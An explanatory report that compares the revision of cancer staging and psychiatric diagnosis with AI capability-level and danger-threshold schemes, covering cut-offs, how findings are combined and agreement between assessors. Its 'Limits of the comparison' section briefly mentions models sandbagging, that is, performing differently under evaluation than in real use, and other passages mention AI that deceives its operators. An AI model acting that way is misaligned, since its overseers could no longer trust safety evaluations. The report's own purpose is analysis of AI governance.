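# What the Revision of Cancer Staging and Psychiatric Diagnosis Teaches About AI Capability Levels

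## What cancer stages, psychiatric diagnoses and AI capability levels are

Cancer staging, psychiatric diagnosis and AI capability levels are classification systems. Each sorts cases that differ in many small ways into a short list of named categories, which people use to decide whether to operate, prescribe a drug or restrict who may use an AI system. The staging system that most oncologists use dates from the 1940s, and American psychiatrists have had a standard diagnostic manual since 1952. AI developers began publishing levels for their own systems in 2023, and several now tie security measures and release decisions to those levels.

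Committees have revised the two medical systems many times, and researchers have measured whether two doctors choose the same category for the same patient and whether that category predicts what happens next. The AI schemes are too new to have much of a record of this kind, which is why the medical record is worth examining. No published study seems to make the full comparison, so any application of a medical finding to an AI scheme is this report's inference unless a source is named.

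### Stage, grade and diagnosis

A cancer's stage is one of a few ordered groups that describe how far the disease has spread or progressed. For most solid tumours, the groups run from I to IV. A colon cancer that has reached nearby lymph nodes but no distant organ is stage III. If it has also spread to the liver, it is stage IV.

Grade, unlike stage, describes how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. A pathologist will call a breast tumour grade 1 if its cells still form gland-like structures and seldom divide, and grade 3 if they are disordered and divide fast. A small tumour that has never spread beyond the breast can be grade 3, and, less often, a grade 1 tumour can have spread to the bones.

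A diagnosis identifies which disease a person has. In cancer, a biopsy usually establishes this before staging. Most psychiatric conditions have no comparable test, so the clinician compares the patient's history and behaviour with a written list. For major depressive disorder, the current American list has nine symptoms. The patient must have had at least five during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause real distress or impairment. The diagnosis is yes or no, but it depends on a minimum symptom count that people chose, so someone with four symptoms may be just as miserable and not qualify.

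### Where TNM and DSM-III came from

TNM, the system behind most cancer stages, records the primary tumour (T), spread to the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread, or metastasis (M). According to *TNM History, Evolution and Milestones*, from the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), Pierre Denoix developed it between 1943 and 1952 at the Institut Gustave-Roussy in France. The UICC then set up a clinical staging committee chaired by Denoix, and published the classification as a pocketbook in 1968. Meanwhile, the American Joint Committee on Cancer began publishing its own definitions of the T, N and M categories, so a label's meaning could depend on which manual a hospital used. The two bodies unified their versions in 1987, and the ninth edition appeared in 2025.

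TNM began as a description of anatomy, but it now includes other factors for some cancers. Grade counts towards the classification of soft tissue sarcomas and of bone and prostate tumours, so stage and grade, though distinct in concept, are not fully separate in those cancers. Age is included for thyroid tumours, and blood markers for testicular ones. According to the UICC account, such changes are made mainly by consensus among experts. The organisation has since added a standard review of proposals and regular monitoring of the literature to put more evidence behind that consensus.

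Psychiatry adopted explicit rules later, under pressure from critics, funders and competitors. The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) had 102 broad categories and drew on psychodynamic theory, the tradition of Sigmund Freud and Adolf Meyer. That tradition placed mental health and illness on a continuum and explained many disorders as a failure to adapt to stress. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (Kawa and Giordano, 2012) describes the challenges to this approach. In 1961 Thomas Szasz disputed that psychiatric conditions were true illnesses. Critics inside and outside the profession objected that the border between health and illness was unclear and that diagnoses were unreliable. During the 1970s the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the federal government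 and insurers all cut back their support, partly because they thought the lack of a uniform classification encouraged loose research and needless spending. Psychologists and social workers offered similar therapy at lower prices, so psychiatrists had to show that they treated real diseases and treated them better.

Researchers had already begun working on a remedy. A group at Washington University wrote operational criteria for diagnosis in the early 1970s, and an NIMH study of depression produced the Research Diagnostic Criteria in 1978. DSM-III, published in 1980, extended the method to the whole manual. Its task force, led by Robert Spitzer, gave each disorder inclusion and exclusion criteria and specified how long signs and symptoms had to last. The number of categories rose from 182 in the second edition to 265. According to Kawa and Giordano, the NIMH sponsored field trials of the new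 categories between September 1977 and September 1979. The trials assessed whether different clinicians would reach the same diagnosis, but agreement between clinicians could not settle the harder question of whether the diagnoses picked out real and distinct illnesses.

### Cut-off, reliability and validity

This report uses three terms to separate these questions. A cut-off is the value or count at which a case moves from one level to the next. Five symptoms is a cut-off, and the two-centimetre line in breast cancer is another. A tumour confined to the breast counts as T1 below that size and T2 above it.

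Reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same case the same level. Validity is the degree to which a level tracks what it is meant to track, which is chiefly survival for a cancer stage and danger for an AI danger threshold. A system can be reliable without being valid. If a hospital sorted its cancer patients by month of birth, assessors would almost always agree, but the groups would not predict survival. Low reliability, however, limits validity, because if two doctors put the same patient in different stages, at least one of the stages is a poor guide to that patient's future.

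Cut-offs affect both whether assessors agree and whether they agree about the right thing. Assessors are more likely to disagree when a cut-off is vague, such as "marked" impairment or "meaningful" assistance. If a cut-off is precise but in the wrong place, they can agree without measuring what matters. For example, two teams of evaluators might agree that a model scored 80 per cent on a biology test and still not know whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

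### AI levels that rank general ability

One group of AI schemes rates how capable a system is overall. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known of these. Its levels run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (superhuman) and are based on how well a system performs compared with humans and how wide a range of tasks it can do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The levels are meant to give researchers and policymakers a common language for comparing models and tracking progress.

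Morris and colleagues expect "Expert" systems, at level 3, to bring economic disruption and job losses, and they place most worries about extreme risk, such as a system that deceives its operators, at the two levels above. But they prescribe no safeguards at any level. They call a fuller analysis of the risks at each level a critical step towards a taxonomy that could guide policy. They also suggest that a future AGI test might include items matched to Anthropic's safety levels, which would connect their scale to specific mitigations. A government or company that used "Levels of AGI" as a safeguard trigger, meaning a level that obliges a developer to apply stated protections, would be adding that connection itself.

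The addition would take some work, for reasons given in the paper. Risk does not simply rise with the level, because an Expert system probably removes some hazards of the levels below it, such as botched tasks. Risk also depends heavily on how people use the system, which the paper describes with a separate scale of autonomy, from a human doing everything to an AI acting alone. A model at a given AGI level could be fairly safe as a consultant but rather unsafe as an unattended agent. There is also no agreed way yet to assign a model an AGI level. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark, and they leave open what share of tasks a system must pass to earn a level.

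OpenAI's five levels are a thinner thing, and the public knows them mainly through the press. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported on 11 July 2024 that the company had shown the scale to its employees at a meeting that week. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions, each a single line:

1. Chatbots, with conversational language
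2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

Executives reportedly placed the company at level 1 and close to level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that the list does not mention AGI, the company's stated goal, so a reader cannot tell whether level 4, level 5 or some later level would count as reaching it. The list also mixes kinds of work with degrees of skill. As worded, it ranks a clumsy agent above a brilliant problem-solver, unless each level presupposes the ones below it, which the one-line definitions do not state. The definitions attach no safeguards to any level.

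General ability may still become a trigger. In a post titled *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to a summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. This is still a proposal, and OpenAI has left the exact threshold open. The triggers now in use belong to the other family.

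### AI levels that set danger thresholds

Schemes in this second family are used to assess, one domain at a time, whether a model could contribute to severe harm, rather than how capable it is in general. They resemble psychiatric diagnosis more than "Levels of AGI" does, because the main finding in each domain is whether the model meets a written description. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write and apply such a scheme, and all three link thresholds to safeguards, some more firmly than others.

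Anthropic came first, in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first policy set out capability levels and the mitigations each would require, and that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. At first "ASL" could refer to a model or to the protections around it, as if one medical label covered both the stage of a disease and its treatment. From October 2024 it referred only to the protections, which correspond to the treatment. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses the term only to distinguish the protections that the company maintains for existing models.

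The thresholds have moved to a separate table, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. They are still tied to safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 set. The company also lists more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. In a March 2025 changelog entry on why it would stop promising to define tests for each next level in advance, Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

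OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs security controls during development and sufficient protection against severe harm before release. A Critical model needs that protection during development as well. This requirement first applied in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated a model Critical.

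Version 2 of that framework, from April 2025, may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI also keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. This document sorts capabilities into three tiers, and its top tier for cyber offence repeats the Critical definition almost word for word under a different label. But the harms it covers start far lower than those in Version 2, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

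Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added a lower level in some domains, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but short of severe. When a model reaches either kind of level, the company must judge before an external release that its mitigations have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and that security around the model is adequate. A Critical level also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind concedes that because the science is still developing, its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective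 analysis".

### Limits of the comparison

Cancer registries hold the records of millions of patients, and doctors eventually learn the outcome for most of them. AI developers have a few dozen models to classify, and the outcomes that matter most have not happened. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote about safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". When a staging committee moves a boundary, it can check the survival curves to see whether the new groups separate better than the old ones. A company that moves a danger threshold has no such data. If it restricts a model and no catastrophe follows, the threshold may have been well placed or unnecessary. Treatment complicates the medical evidence in a similar way, but medicine has enough patients, and enough variation in their treatment, to work on the problem. Models, unlike tumours, may also perform differently under evaluation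 than in real use, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging" and lists as a research topic. The judgement is also getting harder. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February, on its page of policy updates, that confidently ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". These differences probably make psychiatry a closer comparison than oncology, since psychiatrists also apply written criteria without a laboratory test to check them against, although they see far more cases than AI developers do and can follow their patients for years.

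## How measurements are combined into levels and where cut-offs come from

The medical systems and the AI schemes both reduce several findings to one label, so someone has to decide how the findings combine and where each cut-off falls. Cancer staging has the most explicit rules for this, and lung cancer, whose rules changed in January 2025, is a good worked example.

### Staging a lung cancer

To stage a lung cancer, a doctor measures the tumour on a CT scan and checks what it has grown into. Nodes usually call for a PET-CT scan as well, and a biopsy where possible. Each finding then gets a T, N or M category. The Royal College of Pathologists' *UICC staging of lung carcinomas (TNM 9th edition)* (2025) sets out the definitions, which in simplified form are:

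- T (tumour): T1 is up to 30 mm across, T2 up to 50 mm, T3 up to 70 mm and T4 anything larger. Growth into certain structures raises the category whatever the size, so a 15 mm tumour that has invaded the diaphragm is T4.
- N (nodes): N0 means no cancer in the nodes. N1 means nodes within the lung or at its root, N2 means nodes in the middle of the chest on the tumour's side, and N3 means nodes on the opposite side or above the collarbone. N2 divides into N2a, where one group of nodes (a "station") contains cancer, and N2b, where several do.
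- M (distant spread): M0 means none. M1a is spread that remains inside the chest, such as a deposit in the other lung. M1b is a single deposit outside the chest, and M1c is several.

The last step is to look up the combination in a table. The table below covers patients without distant spread and follows the groupings in the College's document and in the Merck Manuals' *International Staging System for Lung Cancer*. The cut-off between T2a and T2b is 40 mm.

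| | N0 | N1 | N2a | N2b | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | IA | IIA | IIB | IIIA | IIIB |
| T2a | IB | IIB | IIIA | IIIB | IIIB |
| T2b | IIA | IIB | IIIA | IIIB | IIIB |
| T3 | IIB | IIIA | IIIA | IIIB | IIIC |
| T4 | IIIA | IIIA | IIIB | IIIB | IIIC |

Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer*, describe a 65-year-old man with a 3 cm tumour in the lower part of his right lung. One station of lymph nodes, just below where the windpipe divides, also appeared to contain cancer. T1 includes tumours up to 3 cm, cancer in one such station is N2a, and no distant spread is M0. The ninth edition places T1 N2a M0 in stage IIB. The eighth edition, which did not separate N2a from N2b, would have placed him in IIIA. The ninth would also have placed him in IIIA if his tumour had measured 31 mm, which is over the T1 limit.

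If the same man had also had a single deposit in his liver, he would have been stage IV without any need for the table, because any distant spread means stage IV regardless of the tumour and nodes. M1a and M1b are stage IVA, and M1c is stage IVB. Argentieri and colleagues' other patient, aged 58, had a tumour growing into a large vein near the heart, cancer in several node stations, and deposits in his liver and bones. The deposits made him stage IVB, and would have done so even with an 8 mm tumour and no cancer in his nodes.

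TNM therefore uses two rules. For patients without distant spread, the stage depends on both tumour and nodes, and the table sets how much each counts. Distant spread overrides everything else because the outlook is much worse. Mets and Smithuis, in *TNM classification 9th edition*, put five-year survival at about 82 per cent for T1 N0 M0 and about 7 per cent for M1c.

Combining the T, N and M categories into a stage loses some information. A small tumour with cancer in several node stations (T1 N2b) and a very large tumour with no cancer in the nodes (T4 N0) are both stage IIIA, although they are quite different problems for a surgeon. Doctors therefore normally record the T, N and M categories as well as the stage.

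### How the lung committee chose its groups

*Out With the Old, in With the New* (Rami-Porta, Asamura and Rusch, 2025) explains how the combinations were assigned to stages. Splitting N2 created groups of patients that earlier editions had not distinguished. The committee used records from tens of thousands of people to see how long patients in each new group survived, then kept the group in its old stage or moved it accordingly. The formal proposal, *International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer Lung Cancer Staging Project* (2024), compared several candidate tables. One of its methods was recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients at the point that best separates longer from shorter survival. The analysts also checked that patients within a group survived for similar lengths of time and that the groups held up broadly across different kinds of patient.

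While preparing the seventh and eighth editions, the committee found that the amount of cancer in the lymph nodes affected survival, but it could confirm this only in patients whose nodes a pathologist had examined after surgery. Doctors also need a stage before they choose a treatment, so the committee left the distinction out. By the ninth edition, scans and needle biopsies had improved, and the difference in survival between patients with cancer in one nodal station and those with cancer in several also appeared when patients were staged before treatment. An AI threshold meant to govern release would likewise have to be measurable before release, because a threshold that evaluators can check only after months of public use cannot inform that decision.

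Even with this much data, some boundaries have no natural place. Argentieri and colleagues write that the burden of distant deposits lies on "a continuum without a clear inflection point". When the committee tried to divide M1c patients, the number and size of the deposits gave inconsistent results, and only the number of organ systems involved gave consistent ones. The committee adopted that split (M1c1 for one system, M1c2 for more) but left both groups in stage IVB, although their survival differed. The size cut-offs for T all fall on whole centimetres. Survival data support them, but the danger from a tumour does not rise suddenly at whole centimetres, so convenience probably played some part.

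### Adding biology to breast cancer staging

Anatomy has become a less complete guide to treatment than it was when Denoix devised TNM. Byrd and Greene, in *The Eighth Edition of TNM*, point out that in breast cancer the tumour's grade, its hormone receptors and its level of HER2, a growth-promoting protein, often matter more than TNM when doctors recommend treatment. The eighth edition from the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC), in use since January 2018, therefore added a "prognostic stage" that combines these factors with T, N and M. It also kept the purely anatomical stage, which hospitals without the extra tests can still use.

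The change can move a patient by more than one stage group. AJCC's *8th edition breast staging* (2018), a set of training slides, includes a woman with a 21 mm tumour and clean lymph nodes. Her tumour was grade 2, had hormone receptors and tested negative for HER2. On anatomy alone she is T2 N0 M0, which is stage IIA in the table reproduced in Fitzgibbons's *Breast Cancer Staging Update* (2018). Her prognostic stage after surgery is IA, two groups lower.

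Every added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Compton (2023), in *Panel Discussion*, calculates the number for breast cancer. Four T categories, four N categories and two M categories give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Adding three grades and a positive or negative result for each of HER2, oestrogen receptors and progesterone receptors multiplies that by 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24, for a total of 768. Each further yes-or-no test would double the total, so ten more tests would bring it to 786,432.

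Not all of these combinations need their own row. Fitzgibbons counted just over 120 in the published prognostic grouping. That is still more than anyone is likely to remember, and Byrd and Greene, who also include gene panels in their count, expected doctors to need a staging calculator.

Compton distinguishes a classifier, which sorts patients into a few ordered groups, from a calculator, which estimates the odds for one person. A classifier can have only as many groups as people can manage, and patients within a group will vary. A calculator avoids both problems, but it has to be good. When the AJCC reviewed 30 such tools for breast cancer, only two met its criteria, and one of those was unavailable at the time.

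AI schemes would face the multiplication problem with far less data. OpenAI's three areas, with three possible ratings in each (below High, High or Critical), already allow 27 combinations. Nobody could estimate the danger of each combination separately, so nearly every cell in such a table for AI would have to be based on judgement.

### Counting symptoms

DSM criteria count symptoms instead of using a table to combine them. The rule for major depression, which requires five of nine symptoms, is easy to apply, but patients with many different combinations of symptoms meet it.

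A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, but 29 include neither low mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227 that qualify. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* cites a study by Zimmerman and colleagues that found 170 of the 227 among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients.

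Two people who each have five of the nine symptoms of major depression must share at least one, but they may share only one. Suppose one patient has low mood, poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another has lost interest in everything, feels worthless, cannot concentrate, thinks often of death, and sleeps twelve hours a day. Both have major depression, but the only criterion they share is disturbed sleep, which the manual counts as one symptom whether a patient sleeps too little or too much.

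The number of different profiles that qualify for a diagnosis grows if each complaint counts separately. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* puts this number at 16,400 for major depression and 636,120 for post-traumatic stress disorder. *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* cites data on 3,703 depressed outpatients, of whom only 2 per cent had the most common profile and 14 per cent had a profile that nobody else in the sample shared.

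Counting also treats every symptom as equal. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* notes that a patient can meet the ninth criterion for depression through recurrent thoughts of death or by attempting suicide. Either adds one to the total, the same as fatigue. A psychiatrist would treat a suicide attempt as an emergency, but the count does not reflect this. An AI scheme that counted warning signs, such as "meets four of seven indicators", would have the same weakness unless it gave graver signs more weight or let one of them set the level alone, as distant spread does in cancer staging.

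### Where five symptoms and twelve months came from

The best-known account of the five-symptom rule comes from Robert Spitzer, who led the DSM-III task force. MDedge's *Dr. Robert Spitzer*, a personal tribute, recounts a conversation in which the writer asked him how the task force had chosen five. Spitzer replied that it was a consensus: he and his colleagues had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a patient ought to have, and had settled on what he called an arbitrary number. When asked why it was not four or six, he answered, "Because four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much."

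This is one man's recollection, which the writer says he told with a smile, and it probably makes the process sound more casual than it was. A poll of experienced clinicians is some evidence about where illness begins to need treatment, but it differs in kind from the survival analysis behind the lung table. A reader cannot tell from the finished manual which kind of evidence was used.

Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for people whose grief stays intense and disabling long after a death, and the DSM sets the minimum at 12 months. *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026) reports that this threshold was set more conservatively than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash. If so, the cut-off partly reflects how much medical involvement in mourning the public would accept. That may be a fair consideration, because a profession that loses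 public trust will help fewer people, and many would object to a doctor calling a widow ill after half a year. But the rule excludes people who still cannot function at eight or nine months.

The article contrasts these cut-offs with the ones for high blood pressure, which doctors set to manage the risk of heart disease. It argues that DSM thresholds do not clearly optimise anything. It accepts expert guesses as a starting point but says the next manual should state what evidence, if any, supports each threshold, and whether a different one would suit a different clinical purpose.

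AI danger thresholds lack outcome data, so they are closer to Spitzer's five-symptom cut-off for depression than to a blood-pressure limit. That is a good reason for developers to do what the article asks of psychiatry. A company could state whether it set a threshold where its experts expect serious harm to become possible, where its tests can still detect a difference, or where it thinks it can afford the safeguards. Thresholds set for these different reasons would need revision at different times.

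### The "Levels of AGI" matrix

"Levels of AGI" gives precise cut-offs for performance on a single task, but no finished rule for combining tasks. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. For example, they would measure its English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Their matrix classifies systems by both this comparison and scope. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, from September 2023, and omit Level 0, which covers software without AI.

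| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
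| 5 Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

The same percentile can be easy or hard to reach, depending on who has the skill. A system at the 50th percentile for essay writing matches the median literate adult, while one at the 50th percentile for tax law matches the median tax lawyer on a task that most people could not do at all.

A narrow system's level follows fairly directly from its results on its task. A general system has to reach the level's percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are also uneven across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

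The missing share can change a system's level. Suppose evaluators test a system on 100 tasks, and it reaches the 50th percentile on 85 of them and does about as well as an unskilled person on the other 15. The system is Competent if the rule requires 80 per cent of tasks, but Emerging if it requires 90 per cent, a possible rule that Morris and colleagues mention but do not adopt.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark that keeps growing as testers think of new tasks. If testers added ten and the system failed them all, it would have passed 85 out of 110, or 77 per cent, and would lose its Competent rating under the 80 per cent rule too, even though it was no less able than before. If learning new skills were compulsory and was among the original 15 failures, the system would not be Competent under either rule. A government that wrote "Competent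 AGI" into a law today would be leaving these choices to whoever built the test.

### One score for everything

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies how to combine measurements into a single score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, so a system that passes everything scores 100 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scores still show how the method works.

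GPT-5's total combined very uneven scores. It received the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 3 for speed and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum "can obscure critical failures in bottleneck capabilities". For example, a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory at all. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

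Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar objection to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed earns 9 points towards general intelligence even if it can retain nothing from one session to the next. Adding up scores also fits poorly with Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts. An engine with no fuel pump does not run, but if the pump were one of ten equally weighted parts and the rest worked perfectly, the engine would still score 90 per cent.

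Other formulas give very different overall scores from the same results. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten ability scores is 57 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because one of the scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average for letting exceptional strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. Its alternative combines a range of averages, from ones that let strengths make up for weaknesses to ones that mostly do not. According to a post titled *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, this method gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent, compared with the post's figure of 58 per cent for the ordinary average.

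Which number is right depends on whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses, and that may vary by use. A model without lasting memory may translate well but manage a year-long project poorly. Averaging is plainly wrong for rating danger. If doctors averaged T, N and M, a patient with a tiny tumour, clean nodes and a deposit in the brain would get a middling score.

### Separate scales and the highest tier

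The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, avoids the problem by giving no total. Its AI Capability Indicators, published as a beta version, have nine scales of five levels each: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. A reader can see where a system is strong and weak.

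The same difficulty arises within each scale. The language scale combines six dimensions, and the social interaction scale combines seven. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT had a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. The ratings are out of date, but the two systems are rather like the two depressed patients in having little in common beyond their label.

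A regulator also can't tell from nine scales alone when to act. It would have to choose which scales matter and set a cut-off on each, and those choices would become the real trigger for safeguards.

A third approach sets the level by the worst finding. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access to AI, from systems that anyone may download to systems open only to vetted organisations. They assess a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these assessments indicates. A moderately capable model that can act for long periods with little supervision may therefore be placed in the top tier because of its autonomy alone, even if it is described as a teaching tool.

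Letting the most serious finding set the tier seems the better rule for danger, and it matches how TNM treats distant spread. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer because it is bad at hacking. But the tier doesn't show which finding put the system there. One system might be in the top tier because it is extremely capable, and another because a bank lets a fairly ordinary model trade on its behalf. The two would need different precautions.

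The rule is also sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a system belongs in the lowest tier on all four counts, and each assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly placing it higher. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system ends up in a higher tier is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. With ten assessments it would be about 40 per cent. Adding a test can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so a regulator that keeps adding tests will place more systems in the top tier even if the systems stay the same.

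Whichever rule a scheme adopts, publishing the separate findings lets other people check it. Critics of the Hendrycks score could recalculate it within weeks because the paper printed all ten results for each model. If it had printed only overall scores such as 57 per cent, they could have criticised the formula but not shown how much the scores depended on it.

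## Whether different assessors assign the same level

In the lung cancer table, the same findings always give the same stage. Two doctors can still stage one patient differently if they read the scan differently, and this problem is worse in psychiatry, where most findings come from an interview. In the early 1970s the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose a mood disorder. The profession responded with explicit criteria, like those introduced in DSM-III, and several studies have since measured how well they work.

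### Kappa and chance agreement

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases in which two assessors choose the same category. It flatters them, because some matches happen by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

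The correction for chance matters most when one category is rare. Suppose two evaluators each rate 20 AI models as dangerous or not, and each picks out one dangerous model, but not the same one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent. If each had picked one model at random, their expected agreement would be slightly higher, at 90.5 per cent (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

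In the largest recent test of psychiatric diagnosis, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Chance agreement was 13.1 per cent, and the chance-corrected agreement coefficient was 0.48. These figures imply that two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 per cent of the time (0.131 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.131) = 0.548).

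That study used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for many assessors who each rate only a few cases. Cohen's kappa is the usual coefficient when two assessors both rate every case. Readers can interpret alpha on the same scale as kappa.

### The study of 1,038 doctors

Boberg and colleagues ran their survey in 2025, in 15 European and four South American countries. All participants worked in adult psychiatry, and 639 were qualified psychiatrists. Each participant received two of nine cases at random and picked a diagnosis for each from a list of 30, taken from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. This produced 1,902 diagnoses.

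The doctors matched the reference diagnosis 66 per cent of the time. Senior psychiatrists had set the reference diagnoses by consensus, so the figure measures agreement with a panel of experts, not with a laboratory result. Agreement varied widely between cases. On the bipolar case 94 per cent of doctors matched the panel, and on the depression case 88 per cent did. On one of the three schizophrenia cases only 37 per cent matched it, while 41 per cent diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder.

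Experience made no significant difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among trainees, and doctors with 15 or more years in the field agreed with each other no better than beginners. Signs of psychosis take precedence under ICD-10, but experienced doctors did not apply this rule consistently. Many doctors seem to have fixed on a conspicuous symptom, such as an obsession, and given too little weight to signs of psychosis.

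The 0.48 figure probably overstates agreement in ordinary practice. Every doctor read identical information, whereas two interviewers may hear different things from the same patient. The short list of diagnoses and the decision to count related diagnoses as one also raised agreement. But nobody told the participants to work through the criteria one by one, and doing so might have raised the figure. The figure also depends on the choice of cases. Four of the nine came from the schizophrenia spectrum, where agreement was worst, and a set with more cases like the bipolar one would have produced a higher figure.

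### The DSM field trials

In the DSM-III field trials, pairs of clinicians used the new criteria to assess real patients in ordinary clinics. About two-thirds of the patients had two separate interviews, a design called test-retest. For the rest, one clinician conducted a single interview and both rated it. Boberg and colleagues list the resulting kappas as 0.72 overall and 0.81 for schizophrenia, compared with 0.57 for schizophrenia in a 1974 review by Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss. Explicit criteria appeared to have improved agreement between clinicians.

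The DSM-5 trials came three decades later, at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. Two randomly chosen clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed in their usual way and then completed a computerised checklist of symptoms. The centres did not exclude patients who had several disorders at once or whose symptoms were unclear.

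Kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59) and 0.28 for major depression (0.20 to 0.35). It was much higher for some diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder at 0.67, and almost exactly zero for a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression.

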